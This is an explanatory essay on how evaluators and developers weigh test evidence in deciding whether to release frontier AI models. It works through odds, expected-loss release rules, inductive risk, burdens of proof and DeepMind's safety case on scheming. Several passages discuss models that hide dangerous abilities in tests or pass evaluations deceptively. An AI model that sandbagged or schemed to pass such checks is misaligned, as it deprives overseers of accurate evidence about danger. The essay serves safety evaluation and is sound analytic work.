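The two reviewers who weighed DeepMind's evidence found the exercise useful because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they didn't find the results directly useful. The probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped, so combining the results precisely would have been misleading. In any case, the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

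Both verbal and numerical estimates can mislead decision-makers, and Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of each. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials took the phrase "fair chance" to mean different things, which contributed to the failure. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed in 1986, engineers were worried about how its seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that made the risk look too small.

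Combining numbers can also make a case look worse than it is. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument that a model couldn't help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to be right, so to be 95% confident in the whole, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). They doubted that anyone could be that confident about claims that depend on predicting the future.

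They used methods that Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed but no longer recommend for general use. Multiplying confidences makes sense when every component has to be right. But suppose a developer has two independent arguments for the same claim, either of which would be enough alone, and is 90% confident in each. Multiplying gives 81%, which is lower than the confidence in either argument, when the chance that at least one is right is 99%.

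Evaluators can therefore reasonably refuse to give a single precise number. But whoever decides on release needs some idea of how probable danger is, because they can't decide from "weak support" alone. A rough range would often be enough, since people don't need to agree on one estimate if every plausible estimate leads to the same decision.

### How the cost of a mistake sets the standard

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

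Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, which is sensible because the same hypothesis may matter to many decisions, and a mistake may do more harm in some than in others. An evaluator could likewise report the probability that a model is dangerous and let a regulator weigh the consequences. But some value judgements are hard to leave to the regulator. An evaluator who has to score a borderline response as harmful or harmless must decide which mistake would be worse, and that decision affects the reported probability.

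Once we have the odds, we can work out when to release. Suppose a needless delay, in which the developer holds back a safe model, costs 1 unit. Releasing a dangerous model costs L units, and the right decision costs nothing. If the probability of danger is p, releasing has an expected cost of p × L, and delaying has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1. Releasing is better when:

p × L < 1 − p, or p/(1 − p) < 1/L

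The left side of the second formula is the odds of danger, so this formula is the rule Kaur sets out for regulators. If L is 100, the probability of danger has to be below about 1%. If the odds were even before testing, a null result has to be more than 100 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If the prior probability of danger was 20%, it has to be more than 25 times as likely.

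The table shows how the standard changes with L. The last two columns assume a prior probability of 20%, and the last column also assumes a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| L | Highest acceptable probability of danger | Likelihood ratio needed | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | None, since 20% is already acceptable | None |
| 10 | 9.1% | 2.5 | 62% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 25 | 96.2% |
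| 1,000 | 0.1% | 250 | 99.6% |

In the earlier example, a null result from the test with the 90% detection rate lowered the odds of danger to 1 to 38. That is low enough to justify deployment for someone who sets L at 10, but not for someone who sets it at 100.

The developer could repeat the test, but that helps only up to a point. Suppose 5% of dangerous models would hide their abilities in every test of this kind. A dangerous model then has at least a 5% chance of passing every test, however many the developer runs, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 20. That isn't enough for an L of 100, even if the prior probability of danger was only 20%. To raise the ratio above 20, the developer needs a method that would expose the hidden abilities, or some other reason to think that such models are rarer than 5%.

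### When the decision can wait

Watkins defended acting on the best-tested hypothesis when someone has to choose now and has no other basis for choosing. A developer can often delay the decision and use the time to find another basis for it.

Suppose L is 100 and the odds of danger are 1 to 38, a probability of about 2.6%. Releasing the model now has an expected loss of 2.56 units, and holding it back permanently has an expected loss of 0.97. The developer could also wait a few weeks, at a loss of 0.1, and run a second, independent test of the same quality, then release the model if it passes and hold it back if it fails.

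The expected loss from this plan is about 0.41: 0.1 for the wait, 0.26 for the chance that the second test also misses a real danger, and 0.05 for the chance that a false alarm keeps a safe model off the market. Waiting is therefore much better than releasing or withholding the model now, but only if the second test can find what the first one missed. If it would give the same result again, the expected loss from waiting and then releasing rises to 2.66, slightly more than from releasing today.

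Watkins was right that doing nothing also has consequences, so delay isn't always the safe choice. A delayed model can't help a doctor with a diagnosis or a programmer with a security flaw, and the wait may badly harm some of the people it would have helped. If a less careful competitor is about to release something similar, holding back may prevent little harm. Holding back a public release also doesn't remove the risks of using the model inside the company, which DeepMind's case was about.

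We can include all of them in the formula, since whatever makes delay more harmful or less useful makes L smaller. But a developer isn't the best judge of L, because it bears much of the loss from its own delays, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a dangerous release. Suppose the true L is 100, but the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm and all of the loss from delay. Its own L is then 10. At odds of 1 to 38, it would release the model even though holding it back would be better for everyone taken together. The argument about competitors also needs care, because each competitor can use it to justify releasing first.

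Good reviews also take time. The outside review of DeepMind's case appeared about 11 months after the case, which DeepMind had meant to cover the model's immediate successors for only four months. Two of the reviewers have since studied how hurried decisions affect the people who make them. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a safety case no longer shows that anyone understands the risks, particularly if an AI system helped write it. They propose that whoever approves a release should first show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They have designed ways to check this but haven't yet tested them on real decision-makers.

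### Who has to prove what

The way a developer words a null result can suggest who has the burden of proof. "We found no evidence that the model is dangerous" suggests that the model is safe unless someone shows otherwise, while "We cannot rule out that the model is dangerous" suggests that it is dangerous unless someone shows it is safe. Both sentences could be true of the same test, including the one that left a 2.6% probability of danger, but neither establishes whether 2.6% is low enough to deploy the model.

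DeepMind described its conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro in more than one way. The summary of its paper says the model is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming. The diagram of the argument makes a stronger claim, that the model "could not" cause severe harm, and doesn't mention scheming. A decision-maker who read only the diagram might think the case also covered accidents and misuse. The terms "severe harm" and "internal deployment" were also vague. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, which greatly affects how much harm a mistake could do.

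No test can completely rule out a danger, so "cannot rule out" is too strict a standard if taken literally. It becomes usable if the developer says how improbable the danger has to be. The developer can also release a model with extra safeguards instead of withholding it, as the companies did that could not rule out in 2025 that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Under the rule, a safeguard that prevents nine tenths of the harm lowers L from 100 to 10, so odds of 1 to 38 become acceptable. But the developer then has to test whether the safeguard works that well.

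Barrett, Fox and colleagues note that the car and aircraft industries have standards for how much evidence a given level of risk requires, but that the most advanced AI had none. So each developer had to choose its own standard. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting the acceptable odds before anyone sees the results.

### Safety claims as conjectures

Navaie proposes treating safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests, and he puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a system is safe. Because some harms would be irreversible, he thinks people should examine every such claim as though it were false. He asks for stronger evidence as the possible harm becomes worse and harder to undo, which is close to Rudner's view. He doesn't set a numerical standard like aviation's, because AI researchers lack the historical data and well-defined types of failure that would make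 one meaningful.

Examining a claim as though it were false is useful when looking for defeaters, but it would be a bad way to decide what to believe. Someone who starts out certain that a model is dangerous gives "safe" a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Navaie also says that even a 0.1% risk of failure could hide an existential catastrophe. Under the 1/L rule, a 0.1% probability of danger is too high if a missed danger would be more than about 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay. That is easy to believe of an existential catastrophe, but not of every harm that safety researchers study.

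He goes further and says that passing a test may itself be evidence that a model is deceptive. It can be, but the evidence is usually very weak. Suppose a deceptive model always passes and a safe one passes 95% of the time. A pass then favours "deceptive" over "safe" by only 1.05 to 1. It is also strong evidence against the model being openly dangerous, so the overall probability of danger will often fall.

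Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for AI safety research, with a scoring system for journals, funders and laboratories. One principle calls for independent verification, and his early results suggest that it is needed. In a pilot study of 10 papers on AI alignment, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Because the sample was very small, the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%. Navaie was also the only judge, and a larger study with a second judge is under way.

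The code is meant to make safety claims easier to check, not to certify that any system is safe. Navaie compares it to the standards for clinical trials, which make claims about treatments more reliable even though no trial can cover every patient. The comparison is fair, but medical regulators both check how a trial was done and decide whether doctors may prescribe the drug. To make that decision, they have to treat the trial as evidence about patients who weren't in it.
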